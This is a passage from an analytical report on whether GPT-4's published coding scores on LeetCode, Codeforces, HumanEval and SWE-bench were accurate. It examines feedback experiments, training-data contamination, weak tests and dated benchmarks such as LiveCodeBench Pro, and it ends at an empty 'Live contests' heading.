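GPT-4's own plans had no clear effect. The score on new problems rose by eight points, but this is within the margin of error. The researchers also found no significant benefit from having GPT-4 revise its plans before writing any code.

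### Smaller gains on LeetCode

Josifoski and colleagues tested the same kinds of feedback on 558 LeetCode problems, 93 for each combination of difficulty and period. They did not test human plans on these problems.

| Problems | One call | Request to reconsider | Criticism without test results | Test results | Criticism based on test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, easy | 97.8% ± 3.1 | 97.8% ± 3.1 | 97.8% ± 3.1 | 97.8% ± 3.1 | 97.8% ± 3.1 |
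| Old, medium | 93.4% ± 5.4 | 93.4% ± 5.4 | 91.1% ± 6.0 | 94.5% ± 5.0 | 93.4% ± 5.4 |
| Old, hard | 66.7% ± 10.9 | 67.9% ± 10.6 | 66.6% ± 10.9 | 73.6% ± 10.0 | 72.2% ± 10.4 |
| New, easy | 76.3% ± 8.6 | 77.2% ± 8.1 | 73.1% ± 8.7 | 84.0% ± 7.3 | 83.8% ± 7.4 |
| New, medium | 25.1% ± 8.9 | 30.5% ± 9.4 | 25.1% ± 8.7 | 32.8% ± 9.6 | 34.9% ± 9.7 |
| New, hard | 8.0% ± 5.5 | 11.5% ± 6.6 | 9.2% ± 5.9 | 10.4% ± 6.3 | 9.2% ± 6.0 |

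Revising its code after seeing test results raised GPT-4's scores on new easy and medium problems by 7.5 to 9.8 points. On the 93 new hard problems, GPT-4 solved only one or two more. The intervals overlap in every row. However, the scores in each row come from the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison could still show a significant difference.

GPT-4's own plans were no better here. They changed the scores on new easy, medium and hard problems by +2.3, +3.2 and −3.4 points.

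Josifoski and colleagues suspect that revision helped less on LeetCode because its example tests are simpler. If a wrong program passes all the examples, GPT-4 gets no sign that anything needs fixing. On Codeforces, most of GPT-4's wrong programs fail the first test, so it usually gets a failed test to use in its revision.

### The gap between old and new problems

Better help could raise GPT-4's scores on old and new problems equally, or it could narrow the gap between them. On Codeforces, the gap shrank slightly with revision and much more with a human plan:

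| Method | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.8% | 26.9% | 44.9 ± 16 | 6.9 |
| Criticism based on test results | 84.4% | 47.5% | 36.9 ± 15 | 6.0 |
| Human plan | 82.8% | 74.5% | 8.3 ± 14 | 1.6 |
| Human plan and criticism based on test results | 94.8% | 80.8% | 14.0 ± 11 | 4.3 |

The margins combine the intervals for the old and new problems. With revision, the gap was eight points smaller, but that difference is well within the margins, so revision may not have narrowed the gap at all. With both a plan and revision, the gap was about 31 points smaller, which is too large a difference to dismiss as chance.

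However, the gap narrowed partly because GPT-4 already solves 94.8% of the old problems. Its score on them can't rise much further, so any improvement on new problems narrows the gap. The last column avoids this by comparing the odds of success. With a plan and revision, the odds were still 4.3 times as high on old problems as on new ones. This ratio is very uncertain because GPT-4 failed only three or four of the old problems, but it is a reason to doubt that the difference had nearly disappeared.

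This weakness is smaller in the result for the human plan alone, because GPT-4 solved 82.8% of the old problems, which left room for improvement. The gap was only 8.3 points, which is compatible with no gap given that each group had 68 problems.

### Did GPT-4 lack the idea or the ability to code it?

GPT-4 seems to have failed new problems mostly because it didn't find the idea for the algorithm. Given a description of the solution, it could write a correct program for about three-quarters of them.

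Two other comparisons support this reading. With its own plans, GPT-4 scored 34.9% on new problems, less than half its score with human plans, so the benefit came from the content of the human plans and not from planning itself. On old problems, a human plan added 11.0 points, about as much as test-based criticism (12.6). On new problems, where GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned the idea already, the plan added 47.6 points and the criticism 20.6. If GPT-4 had learned the ideas behind many old problems from its training data, a plan would often have given it no new information.

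The first objection is that GPT-4 made only one call in the baseline but could make several when it revised. If it had a 26.9% chance of solving each new problem, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed on 46.6% of them (1 − 0.731²), almost as many as it solved with criticism. Its chances probably varied between problems, so it would need more than two attempts to reach that share. But in Huang and colleagues' Codeforces test, five samples also roughly doubled the share of easy new problems that GPT-4 solved at least once.

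Asking GPT-4 to reconsider was a partial control, because it also gave GPT-4 another chance and did not raise its score on new problems. But GPT-4 still had its old program in the prompt, and it had no test results for deciding when to stop. The experiment lacked a control that generated fresh programs and filtered them with the example tests, using as much compute as the revision loop. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 20.6-point gain came from the feedback.

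Extra attempts can't explain the rise from 26.9% to 74.5% with the human plan alone, because GPT-4 wrote one program with the plan and one without it.

A more serious difficulty is that the plans came from editorials written by people who already knew the solution. Even a short description may give the key observation, a formula, the right data structure and the order of the steps. For an easy Codeforces problem, that may leave only a few lines of code to write. The 74.5% therefore shows that GPT-4 could often turn a correct explanation into a program, but not that a vague hint would have been enough or that GPT-4 could have worked out the remaining details itself. Retesting it with each editorial cut to a single sentence would help show whether it needed the extra detail.

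Little can be inferred about ordinary collaboration from the results with editorials, either, because a person has to know how to solve a problem to write its editorial. The results show that GPT-4's weakness is in coming up with the idea for a solution. This is still an important weakness, because finding the idea is a large part of contest programming.

### Human feedback on later problems

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a separate test with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, in *ELABORATION*. They collected 8,320 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder and, for each model, separated those that might have been in its training data from those published after its cutoff.

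For the large test, OpenAI's o1-mini played the part of a human helper at every stage, from understanding the problem to debugging. As a "student" it relied on its own knowledge. As a "teacher" it could also use the researchers' notes on each problem, including correct solutions. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were:

| Help | Possibly contaminated problems | Unseen problems | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
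| None | 39.9% | 32.8% | 7.1 |
| Simulated student | 44.6% | 37.6% | 7.0 |
| Simulated teacher | 54.0% | 43.1% | 10.9 |

Help raised the scores on both sets but didn't narrow the gap between them. Even with access to correct solutions, the score on unseen problems stayed far below the 74.5% that Josifoski and colleagues got with editorials. This counts against the idea that GPT-4 could nearly always solve a problem once given the method. It doesn't refute the idea, because o1-mini may have explained the solutions badly, and the two experiments used different problems.

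Yang and colleagues also compared the stages, averaging over several models. Feedback helped most while the model was writing code, more than during planning. The coding feedback could include a solution strategy as well as help with implementation, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the models were weak at coding. In one example, a teacher's advice on placing eight chess queens so that none attacks another describes almost the whole algorithm.

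The models chose the right type of algorithm for 41% of hard problems, on average, but solved only 3.4% of unseen hard problems. After choosing a shortest-path algorithm, for instance, a model may still have to do the difficult part, such as working out what the points and paths should represent. An editorial usually explains that part as well as the algorithm.

Real people helped GPT-4 Turbo more than the simulated ones. Five computer science graduate students worked with it on 300 unseen problems, 100 at each level of difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo first revised its programs automatically, using error messages and comments from o1-mini. The students then pointed out errors in words, without editing the code, for up to ten rounds:

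| Difficulty | First program | After automatic revision | After human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 73% | 92% |
| Medium | 27% | 33% | 65% |
| Hard | 6% | 8% | 29% |
| All | 33% | 38% | 62% |

About 81% of the errors that people pointed out were real, compared with 23% for the automatic method. When the feedback was accurate, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 87% of the errors that people found and 75% of those found automatically. These results, like Olausson and colleagues' experiment, suggest that the models were better at fixing correctly identified errors than at identifying them.

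The types of error also fit that account. GPT-4 Turbo could write valid Python, but its programs often didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues counted 383 errors in the original programs. Only 33 were in categories such as missing imports or faulty declarations. The other 350 concerned what the program did, including 142 cases of incomplete code and 87 of reasoning that went in the wrong direction.

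Like the revision experiment on Codeforces, the experiment with human feedback did not control for the number of attempts. The students' feedback came after the automatic revisions and added up to ten more rounds, but the researchers did not test ten more rounds without the students. The process also continued until the program passed all the tests or the rounds ran out, so it depended on tests that a contestant wouldn't have.

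### Does feedback beat another fresh attempt?

By 2026, researchers were testing newer models and adding some of the missing controls. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google up to four rounds of revision. Their scores rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. On HumanEval, the models fixed about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong answer.

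The error messages came from the same tests that decided the score, which makes revision easier than in a contest. Arimbur reports the share of problems solved within five attempts as "cumulative pass@1", which a reader could mistake for a first-attempt score.

For four of the models, Arimbur compared five attempts with revision against five fresh samples on HumanEval:

| Model | With revision | Fresh samples |
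|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The differences are small, at most six problems out of 164, but revision used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The two methods also used different temperatures, so feedback isn't the only difference between the columns.

Arimbur's evidence on harder problems is limited. On 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0% to 16%, and Scout from 6% to 14%. The other two models tested each solved one more problem. Arimbur attributes Flash's initial zero partly to the required input and output format, so some of its gain may have come from fixing the format.

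A placebo can separate the value of the test results from the effect of a longer prompt. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, cite a study of this kind as part of a causal account of when revision works. In that study, İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three very small models on 290 cases where a model had already failed eight times. Each method allowed four more programs per case. The published differences imply these numbers of solved cases:

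| What the model saw | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The original prompt only | 26 |
| Its failed program and facts from the tests | 26 |
| Its failed program and generic comments | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The facts from the tests helped, because generic comments in the same format did much less, though this advantage reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases. But the facts only made up for the harm of showing the model its failed program. A fresh attempt without any feedback worked equally well, although this tie doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent.

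Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, got a similar result with somewhat larger models on an extended version of MBPP. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the problems at first and 68.8% after up to eight rounds of revision with test results, a gain of 12.2 points. The proper control, up to eight fresh attempts, gave 74.9%, which was 6.1 points better than revision. With 7 billion parameters, the two methods were about equal, at 81.0% and 82.0%.

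Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which the model stays too close to its failed program. Between 33% and 68% of programs were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it started from scratch. Unlike İşcan, Verma found no clear advantage in giving the model real test results rather than just telling it the program was wrong.

All these models are far smaller than the leading models of their time, so the results don't transfer directly to GPT-4. But across six setups, Verma found that showing a model its failed program did the least harm where first attempts were best. If the same holds for GPT-4, revision should compare well with fresh attempts on easy problems and less well on problems where its first program is usually wrong. Hou and Ji's LeetCode test fits the prediction for easy problems, since GPT-4 solved more of the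 new ones with error messages and a tool for running code than with a repeated prompt. Nobody has published the same comparison for new Codeforces problems, where about three in four of GPT-4's first programs failed.

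## Were the scores OpenAI published too high?

The scores OpenAI published were mostly not too high. GPT-4's LeetCode scores match what outside testers later measured on unseen problems, and its Codeforces rating of 392 was probably too low. The HumanEval score of 67.0% includes some wrong programs that were counted as correct, but the finished model scored higher than that even under stricter tests. The score that critics have lowered most is for fixing bugs in real projects, and OpenAI's 2023 report didn't include it.

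### LeetCode

OpenAI didn't date its 166 LeetCode problems, so nobody outside the company can check directly whether GPT-4 had seen them. The scores themselves are a strong clue, however, when set beside the single-call results of Josifoski and colleagues:

| Difficulty | OpenAI's score | New problems | Old problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.6% ± 13.1 | 76.3% ± 8.6 | 97.8% ± 3.1 |
| Medium | 26.3% ± 9.6 | 25.1% ± 8.9 | 93.4% ± 5.4 |
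| Hard | 6.7% ± 7.3 | 8.0% ± 5.5 | 66.7% ± 10.9 |

At every level, OpenAI's score is within two points of the result for new problems and at least 22 points below the result for old ones. This report calculates the margins for OpenAI's scores from OpenAI's counts.

GPT-4 solved 55 of OpenAI's 166 problems. At the rates Josifoski and colleagues found for new problems, it would also have solved 55 (0.763 × 41 + 0.251 × 80 + 0.080 × 45). At their rates for old problems, it would have solved 145. The rates that Arefin and colleagues found on their own LeetCode problems give 55 for new problems and 114 for old ones. The rates from the Microsoft test of a pre-release GPT-4 on problems from after October 2022 give 65.

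The exact match is partly luck, because the number solved could easily have differed by a dozen in samples of this size. With a difference that large, GPT-4 would have solved only about 42 of the 166 problems if it had seen none of them. OpenAI's overall LeetCode score would then be eight points too high, and about one in eight of the 166 problems would have been old. A larger share of old problems is hard to reconcile with the results.

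The comparison also assumes that the three difficulty levels meant the same thing in both samples. Josifoski and colleagues don't say which version of GPT-4 they used, and OpenAI ran its free-response questions, which probably included LeetCode, on an unfinished version from 23 February 2023. If OpenAI allowed several attempts per problem, GPT-4's first-attempt score would have been lower than the published one. The published score closely matches single-call results, though, which makes it less likely that OpenAI allowed several attempts.

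OpenAI's description of its sources fits the same reading. OpenAI took its exams from the most recent official papers or from study material for 2022 and 2023. If it chose LeetCode problems the same way, most of them would be newer than September 2021. The scores are better evidence against memorisation than OpenAI's contamination check, because a model that had memorised the answers should have solved far more than a quarter of the medium problems.

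### Codeforces

Memorisation can't have raised the Codeforces rating much, because OpenAI used recent contests, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. But OpenAI allowed ten attempts per problem, which would tend to raise the rating compared with a single attempt.

The stronger complaint is that GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 was too low, because the zeros from runs in which it solved nothing pulled the average down from roughly 800.

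The Codeforces user cf_chat_gpt tried a more realistic test by entering live contests with code from GPT-4. *GPT-4 Rating* (2023) reports a maximum rating of 797 after nine rated contests. The problems were certainly unseen, since the contests were still running. The user submitted the code unchanged and gave no hints about the solution, but asked for four or five retries per problem on average. For example, the user asked GPT-4 to try a standard technique, make the program faster, switch between C++ and Python, or fix an error copied into the chat.

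The account solved only six problems: one across six Division 2 contests, one in a Division 3 contest and four across two Division 4 contests. It therefore solved nothing in at least five of the nine contests, which is close to OpenAI's figure of about half. Another nine programs passed the first tests but then exceeded the time limit. The user had often asked GPT-4 for brute force, which means checking every possibility, and it usually produced a program that worked but was too slow.

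The 797 rating is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the account's highest, and the post doesn't give the average or final one. The first three contests used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Nine contests may also be too few for a new account to fall from its starting rating of 1,400 to its proper level. Because of the bonus points for newcomers, a displayed 797 would mean a working rating of 1,097 after three contests but 797 after six. Without the date of the peak, we can't tell which one applies.

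Some features of the test would tend to lower the account's rating. The older models probably did worse than GPT-4 would have done. A person also had to copy each problem and program by hand, and slow submissions lower a contestant's rank. The account shows that GPT-4 could reach a displayed rating about twice OpenAI's figure, but not that its settled rating was near 800.

Simulated ratings are generally hard to interpret. In December 2024, raoxj asked in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* what the rating of 2,727 announced for OpenAI's o3 meant, given how little OpenAI had published about its method.

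A rough check is to work from the problems GPT-4 could solve. Suppose that a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own, and that the chance falls for harder problems according to the Elo formula. Someone rated 392 would then solve about 4% of problems rated 950, the middle of the easy band in Huang and colleagues' test. GPT-4 solved 11.7% of the unseen problems in that band with one program each, which corresponds to a rating of

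950 − 400 × log₁₀(0.883 / 0.117) = 599.

GPT-4 solved 20.1% of the problems at least once in five attempts, which corresponds to a rating of about 710. If the problems were mostly near the bottom of the rating band, with an average rating of 850, the two estimates fall to about 500 and 610.

These figures are crude because the formula assumes that the success rate falls smoothly as problems get harder, whereas GPT-4 solved a few problems almost every time and most of them never. Still, the figures suggest that OpenAI's rating was 100 to 300 points too low. Even a rating of 700 would not make GPT-4 a good contest programmer, so OpenAI's broader conclusion still holds.

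### HumanEval: copies in the training data

The HumanEval score is harder to judge because GPT-4 may have been trained on the test, the test may accept wrong programs, and the result depends on the prompt and model version.

Leaving out the quarter of problems that OpenAI's check flagged lowered the score only from 67.0% to 65.58%. GPT-4 scored about six points higher on the flagged problems than on the others, but only about 41 were flagged, so the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points either way. If the flagged problems were as hard as the rest, even a difference of 22 points, the top of that range, would have added only five or six points to the full score. Copies and solutions that the check missed could have added more.

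GPT-4's results on LeetCode suggest that it could score 67.0% on HumanEval without recalling many solutions. It solved 76% of the new easy problems in Josifoski and colleagues' test and 66% in Arefin and colleagues'. Many HumanEval problems are at least as simple, so a score of about two-thirds is plausible for a model that had never seen them. The comparison is indirect because OpenAI tested the base model on HumanEval, while the LeetCode testers used finished versions. A better check would use new problems written in HumanEval's style, as Zhang and colleagues did for school arithmetic.

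### Does OpenAI's forecast count against memorisation?

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast used a formula of this form:

−(average of ln p) = α × C^(−k)

Here p is the chance of solving a problem with one program, C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are positive numbers that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. As C grows, the left side shrinks towards zero and p rises towards 1. If k were 0.1, a thousand times more computing power would halve the left side. For a single problem, halving it from 1.4 to 0.7 would raise p from about 25% to 50%.

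The logarithm gives a lot of weight to problems that a model rarely solves. An improvement from 1% to 10% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. The logarithm is undefined for a problem that a model never solves, so OpenAI limited the forecast to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of samples.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the predictions for the other five were almost as good, except mainly in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

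If GPT-4 had memorised the solutions and the smaller models had not, it should have scored much higher than forecast. It did not, and in the one case where the forecast was notably wrong, GPT-4 scored lower. This counts against that kind of memorisation.

But the smaller models may have trained on similar data, including the same copies of HumanEval. If recall improves smoothly with model size, the fitted curve would include that improvement, and an accurate forecast wouldn't show how much of the score came from recall. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's error in guessing the next word of OpenAI's internal code, which was kept out of the training set. That forecast was accurate too, and recall can't explain it, but predicting the next word is a different task from writing a correct program.

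The HumanEval forecast therefore makes a sudden increase in memorisation unlikely, but it can't rule out a gradual one. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would need to repeat the forecast with smaller models whose training data contained no HumanEval problems or solutions.

### HumanEval: wrong programs that pass

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, looked for wrong programs that HumanEval had accepted. They built a tool called EvalPlus, which adds tests in these steps:

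1. ChatGPT reads a correct solution and suggests about 30 inputs that might expose mistakes.
2. The tool makes small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more.
3. It runs the model's program and the correct solution on every input and compares the outputs.

The median number of tests per HumanEval problem rose from 7 to 982.5. With one program per problem, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the larger set, or from about 145 problems passed to about 125. About one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

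For example, one of ChatGPT's programs had to return the items that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep the order. None of the original tests caught the mistake.

Liu and colleagues cut the larger set to about 16 well-chosen tests per problem, which were nearly as effective as hundreds. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller set.

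Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One that was meant to check whether a date was valid rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. They rewrote the reference solutions before using them to judge other programs.

GPT-4's stricter score could be slightly too low. Some HumanEval descriptions don't specify which inputs a program should handle, so a reasonable program may fail on an input the description didn't require it to handle. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by writing explicit limits on valid inputs for 83 of the 164 problems.

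If the same share of accepted programs had been wrong in OpenAI's run, its 67.0% would fall to about 58%. This is only an estimate, because Liu and colleagues tested different programs, which scored much higher on the original tests. ChatGPT's score fell by a similar proportion, from 73.2% to 63.4%, so weak tests inflated both models' scores but had little effect on the comparison between them. They could matter more for other comparisons, since two open models based on CodeLlama did no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the larger set.

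### HumanEval: prompts and versions

Most outside testers got higher scores than OpenAI did:

| Tester | Version | Score with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Base model | 67.0% |
| Outside tester, May 2023 | Not specified | about 73% |
| Outside tester with an adjusted prompt, 2023 | Not specified | about 85% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Not specified | 88.4% |
| Li and Murr, 2024 | gpt-4-0613 | 82.7% |
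| Li and Murr, 2024 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 85.7% |
| OpenAI's later tests | gpt-4-1106-preview | 83.7% |
| OpenAI's later tests | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 88.2% |

The tester who got 73% suggested that a slightly better prompt might explain the difference, or that OpenAI might not have set the temperature to 0. The two results for gpt-4-1106-preview differ by only two points, so a change of tester doesn't necessarily make much difference. One comes from *HumanEval on LLMs Revisted in Late 2023* (Li and Murr, 2024) and the other from *simple evals*, a collection of tests and results that OpenAI published later.

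The model version probably matters more. OpenAI's 67.0% came from the base model. The finished model had further training, which may have helped it return a complete function in the requested form and may also have included problems like HumanEval's. OpenAI didn't check the later training data for copies of HumanEval problems, so the higher scores could come from better use of the same skill, practice on similar problems, or recall.

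The later versions are even harder to compare. GPT-4 Turbo's training cutoff was April 2023, nearly two years after HumanEval appeared on GitHub, so the problems and answers had more time to end up in its training data. A rise from 82.7% to 88.2% is also only about nine problems.

The number of attempts can affect the score more than the model version does. Li and Murr report that gpt-4-0613 solved 82.7% of the problems in one attempt and 95.7% within ten. Comparing the ten-attempt result with OpenAI's 67.0% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

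Stricter tests lower GPT-4's score, but using the finished model with a good prompt raises it. With both changes, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 76.2% on the larger set of tests, nine points above OpenAI's 67.0%. So OpenAI's figure was not too high as an estimate of how many HumanEval problems the finished model could solve, though it may have been too high for similar problems the model had never seen.

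### Fixing bugs in real projects

SWE-bench instead tests whether a model can edit a project's code to resolve a bug report or feature request. It contains 2,294 of these, from 12 Python projects on GitHub. *UTBoost* (2025) describes the two sets of tests that determine whether an edit succeeds. One set should fail before the edit and pass afterwards, which shows that the edit fixed the problem. The other should pass both before and after, which shows that the edit didn't break anything else.

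GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47% on SWE-bench's public leaderboard using SWE-agent, a system that lets a model open, search and edit a project's files. Critics cite this as an example of an inflated GPT-4 coding score.

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined the successful edits by hand and concluded that the real figure was 3.97%. The leaderboard files listed 286 successes, but the test logs confirmed only 251 of them. The researchers sorted those 251 as follows:

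| Finding | Edits |
|---|---|
| The report or its comments contained the solution | 82 |
| The edit was wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but passed the tests | 78 |
| The edit was correct | 91 |

The 3.97% is 91 out of 2,294. Elsewhere in the same paper, Aleithan and colleagues give the corrected score as 5.49%, which is 126 out of 2,294. The difference is the 35 successes with no confirmation in the logs. The lower figure therefore counts these 35 edits as failures, although nobody had judged whether they were correct.

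### The objection about hints

Aleithan and colleagues write that models received both the original report and the later comments on it, which SWE-bench stores in a field called "hints_text". Users of the technology forum Hacker News disputed this in a discussion titled *Some critical issues with the SWE-bench dataset*. One quoted a rule from SWE-bench's creators that forbids leaderboard entries from using the field. If SWE-agent followed that rule, a solution that appeared only in the comments could not have helped GPT-4.

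This weakens the claim about leaks but doesn't refute it. Another commenter checked the example Aleithan and colleagues print, from the mathematics library SymPy, and found the solution in the report itself, which GPT-4 did receive. The paper doesn't break down the 82 cases by where the solution appeared, so the number of real leaks could be from one to 82.

The same commenter defended two edits to the web framework Django that Aleithan and colleagues had classed as failures. They had called one incomplete because it lacked some error handling, but that code was already in the file, and the human programmer had only indented it. They had called the other wrong because it reversed a dictionary's keys instead of the dictionary itself, but the two give the same result in Python. The commenter appears to be right in both cases. Since researchers usually print their clearest examples, this casts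 some doubt on how they classed the other 76 edits in that group.

If none of the 82 suspected leaks had reached GPT-4, and the other judgements were right, its score would be 173 out of 2,294, or 7.5%. Counting the 35 unconfirmed successes would raise it to 9.1%. A fair range is therefore about 4% to 9%, though the upper end would be a little higher if more of the rejected edits were correct.

A model that succeeds with a leaked solution still shows some useful skill, since programmers often receive bug reports that suggest a fix and have to apply it correctly. But its success is poor evidence that it can find the fix itself.

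### Newer bug reports

More than 94% of the SWE-bench tasks were older than the models' training cutoffs, so the fixes may also have been in GPT-4's training data. Aleithan and colleagues collected 548 newer tasks, from November 2023 to August 2024, excluding any whose reports contained the solution. They judged three of GPT-4's edits correct, or 0.55%. At the earlier rate of 3.97%, about 22 would have been correct.

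The drop is too large to be chance, but memorisation is only one possible cause. The new set leaves out Django, which now tracks its bug reports outside GitHub, and the newer tasks may be harder in other ways. The same reviewers also judged the edits, and they appear to have made mistakes in the first group, so their judgements here may be wrong too.

Results for the other models were mixed. GPT-4o, using a system called AutoCodeRover, scored 3.83% on the new tasks, compared with 18.83% on the leaderboard. But GPT-3.5 rose from 0.17% to 0.55%, although the paper describes a fall for every model. Each GPT-3.5 score comes from only three or four successes, so the two scores show no clear change. The leaderboard scores also count every edit that passed the tests, while the new scores count only edits that the reviewers accepted.

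SWE-bench Verified, a later selection of 500 tasks, still had this problem, even though OpenAI had 93 professional developers check the tasks for unclear descriptions and unsuitable tests. On this set, Aleithan and colleagues lowered GPT-4's score from 22.4% to 10.0% and classed 37 of its 112 successes as leaks. The objection about hints applies to these cases too. In 2026, researchers were still studying whether models had learned SWE-bench or memorised it (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*).

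### Verdicts

| Score | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode: 75.6% easy, 26.3% medium, 6.7% hard | Josifoski and colleagues found 76.3%, 25.1% and 8.0% on new problems | Not noticeably too high |
| Codeforces: 392 | Recent contests, zeros in the average, and a live account that peaked at 797 | Probably too low |
| HumanEval: 67.0%, effect of copies | 65.58% without the flagged problems, but the check could miss copies and solutions | Perhaps slightly too high |
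| HumanEval: 67.0%, effect of weak tests | Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with more tests | Too high for the programs OpenAI tested, perhaps by nine points |
| HumanEval: 67.0%, effect of prompt and version | Outside runs gave about 73% to 88% | Too low for the finished model |
| SWE-bench: 12.47%, from the leaderboard | Aleithan and colleagues accepted 3.97%, but some of their reasons were wrong | Too high, with a likely range of 4% to 9% |

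## How can a coding test rule out memorised answers and make the number of attempts plain?

The surest way to rule out memorised answers is to test a model on problems written after its training ended. This works only for a while, because the next model may train on those problems. The number of attempts should be easier to make clear, since the tester only has to report it, but many published scores leave it out. Ratings for OpenAI's o4-mini range from 1,793 to 2,719, and much of that range comes from differences in how many attempts it had, which tools it could use and how long it reasoned.

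### Dated problems go stale

The main drawback of a test with dated problems, such as LiveCodeBench, is that someone must keep collecting new problems and tests. Testers must also keep switching to the new problems, and often they don't. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* appeared in November 2026 but used 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to April 2025, to match earlier evaluations. It tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose name suggests that the model dates from July 2025, after those problems came out. The problems may not have been in the model's training data, but their dates don't prove that.

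The scores also become too close together to be useful. On Vals AI's archived *LiveCodeBench leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 90.5% and the model in eleventh place has 87.8%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy test. Its current coding tests are Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, and earlier versions of both are already on the legacy list.

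### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, on the same principle. By 25 April 2025 they had collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC (a contest for university teams) and the IOI (a contest for school pupils). They saved each problem as it appeared in a live contest, before anyone could post a solution. They left out LeetCode because they consider its problems easier and more prone to contamination.

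Problems with a Codeforces rating up to 2,000 count as easy, those from there to 3,000 as medium, and the rest as hard. With one program per problem and no tools, some of the results were:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2,116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1,992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1,777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1,442 |
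| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

The percentages fit 71 easy and 71 medium problems, so GPT-4o apparently solved seven easy problems and no medium ones. With a score of 0 out of 71, its true success rate on medium problems could still be as high as about 4%. GPT-4o's 9.9% on easy problems can't be compared with the 11.7% that GPT-4 scored on new easy problems in 2023, because that earlier easy band stopped at a rating of 1,100.

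Unlike the percentage of problems solved, the rating accounts for their difficulty. For example, o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use a technique called two pointers and only 37% of those that use segment trees. But the segment-tree problems were much harder, with an average difficulty rating of 2,629 compared with 1,777 for the two-pointer problems, and the model's own rating was higher on them (2,495 compared with 1,923).

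Newer models do far better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a LiveCodeBench Pro rating of 2,887 for that model, which dates from early 2026, compared with 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder reports 2,393 for GPT-5.2. Under the rating formula, a model rated 2,887 has about a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, where the hard tier begins. The benchmark keeps adding problems, so ratings from different months may be based on different problems.

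### What dates can't settle

A problem's release date is useful only if the model's training cutoff is known, and nine of the 20 models in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) had no stated cutoff. Zheng and colleagues write that they checked that those nine models came out before the problems did. One of them is a version of GPT-4.5 from 27 February 2025, only eight weeks before the collection ended. CodeElo drew just 387 problems from six months of Codeforces contests, so the 584 problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* can't plausibly all have come from those eight weeks. Either the check did not cover every problem, or the researchers scored GPT-4.5 on a small recent subset.

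New problems can also differ in kind from older ones. On recent contests, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2,300 to around 1,900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points to around 1,400. *LiveCodeBench Pro* suggests that problem-setters may be choosing tasks that current models fail, to stop contestants from cheating with them. A tester who saw only the falling scores might blame memorisation. Running an older model on the same contests would help to distinguish between these explanations.

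A model may be able to solve an unseen problem with a familiar method. Zheng and colleagues found that models did well where a contestant can assemble standard pieces of code, and much worse where the solution depends on noticing something new about the puzzle. Most models' ratings were below 1,500 on game theory and several other problem types that depend on such an observation. A high score on unseen problems rules out recall of whole solutions, but part of it may still come from recalled templates, which is less of a concern because human contestants learn templates too.

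### Live contests

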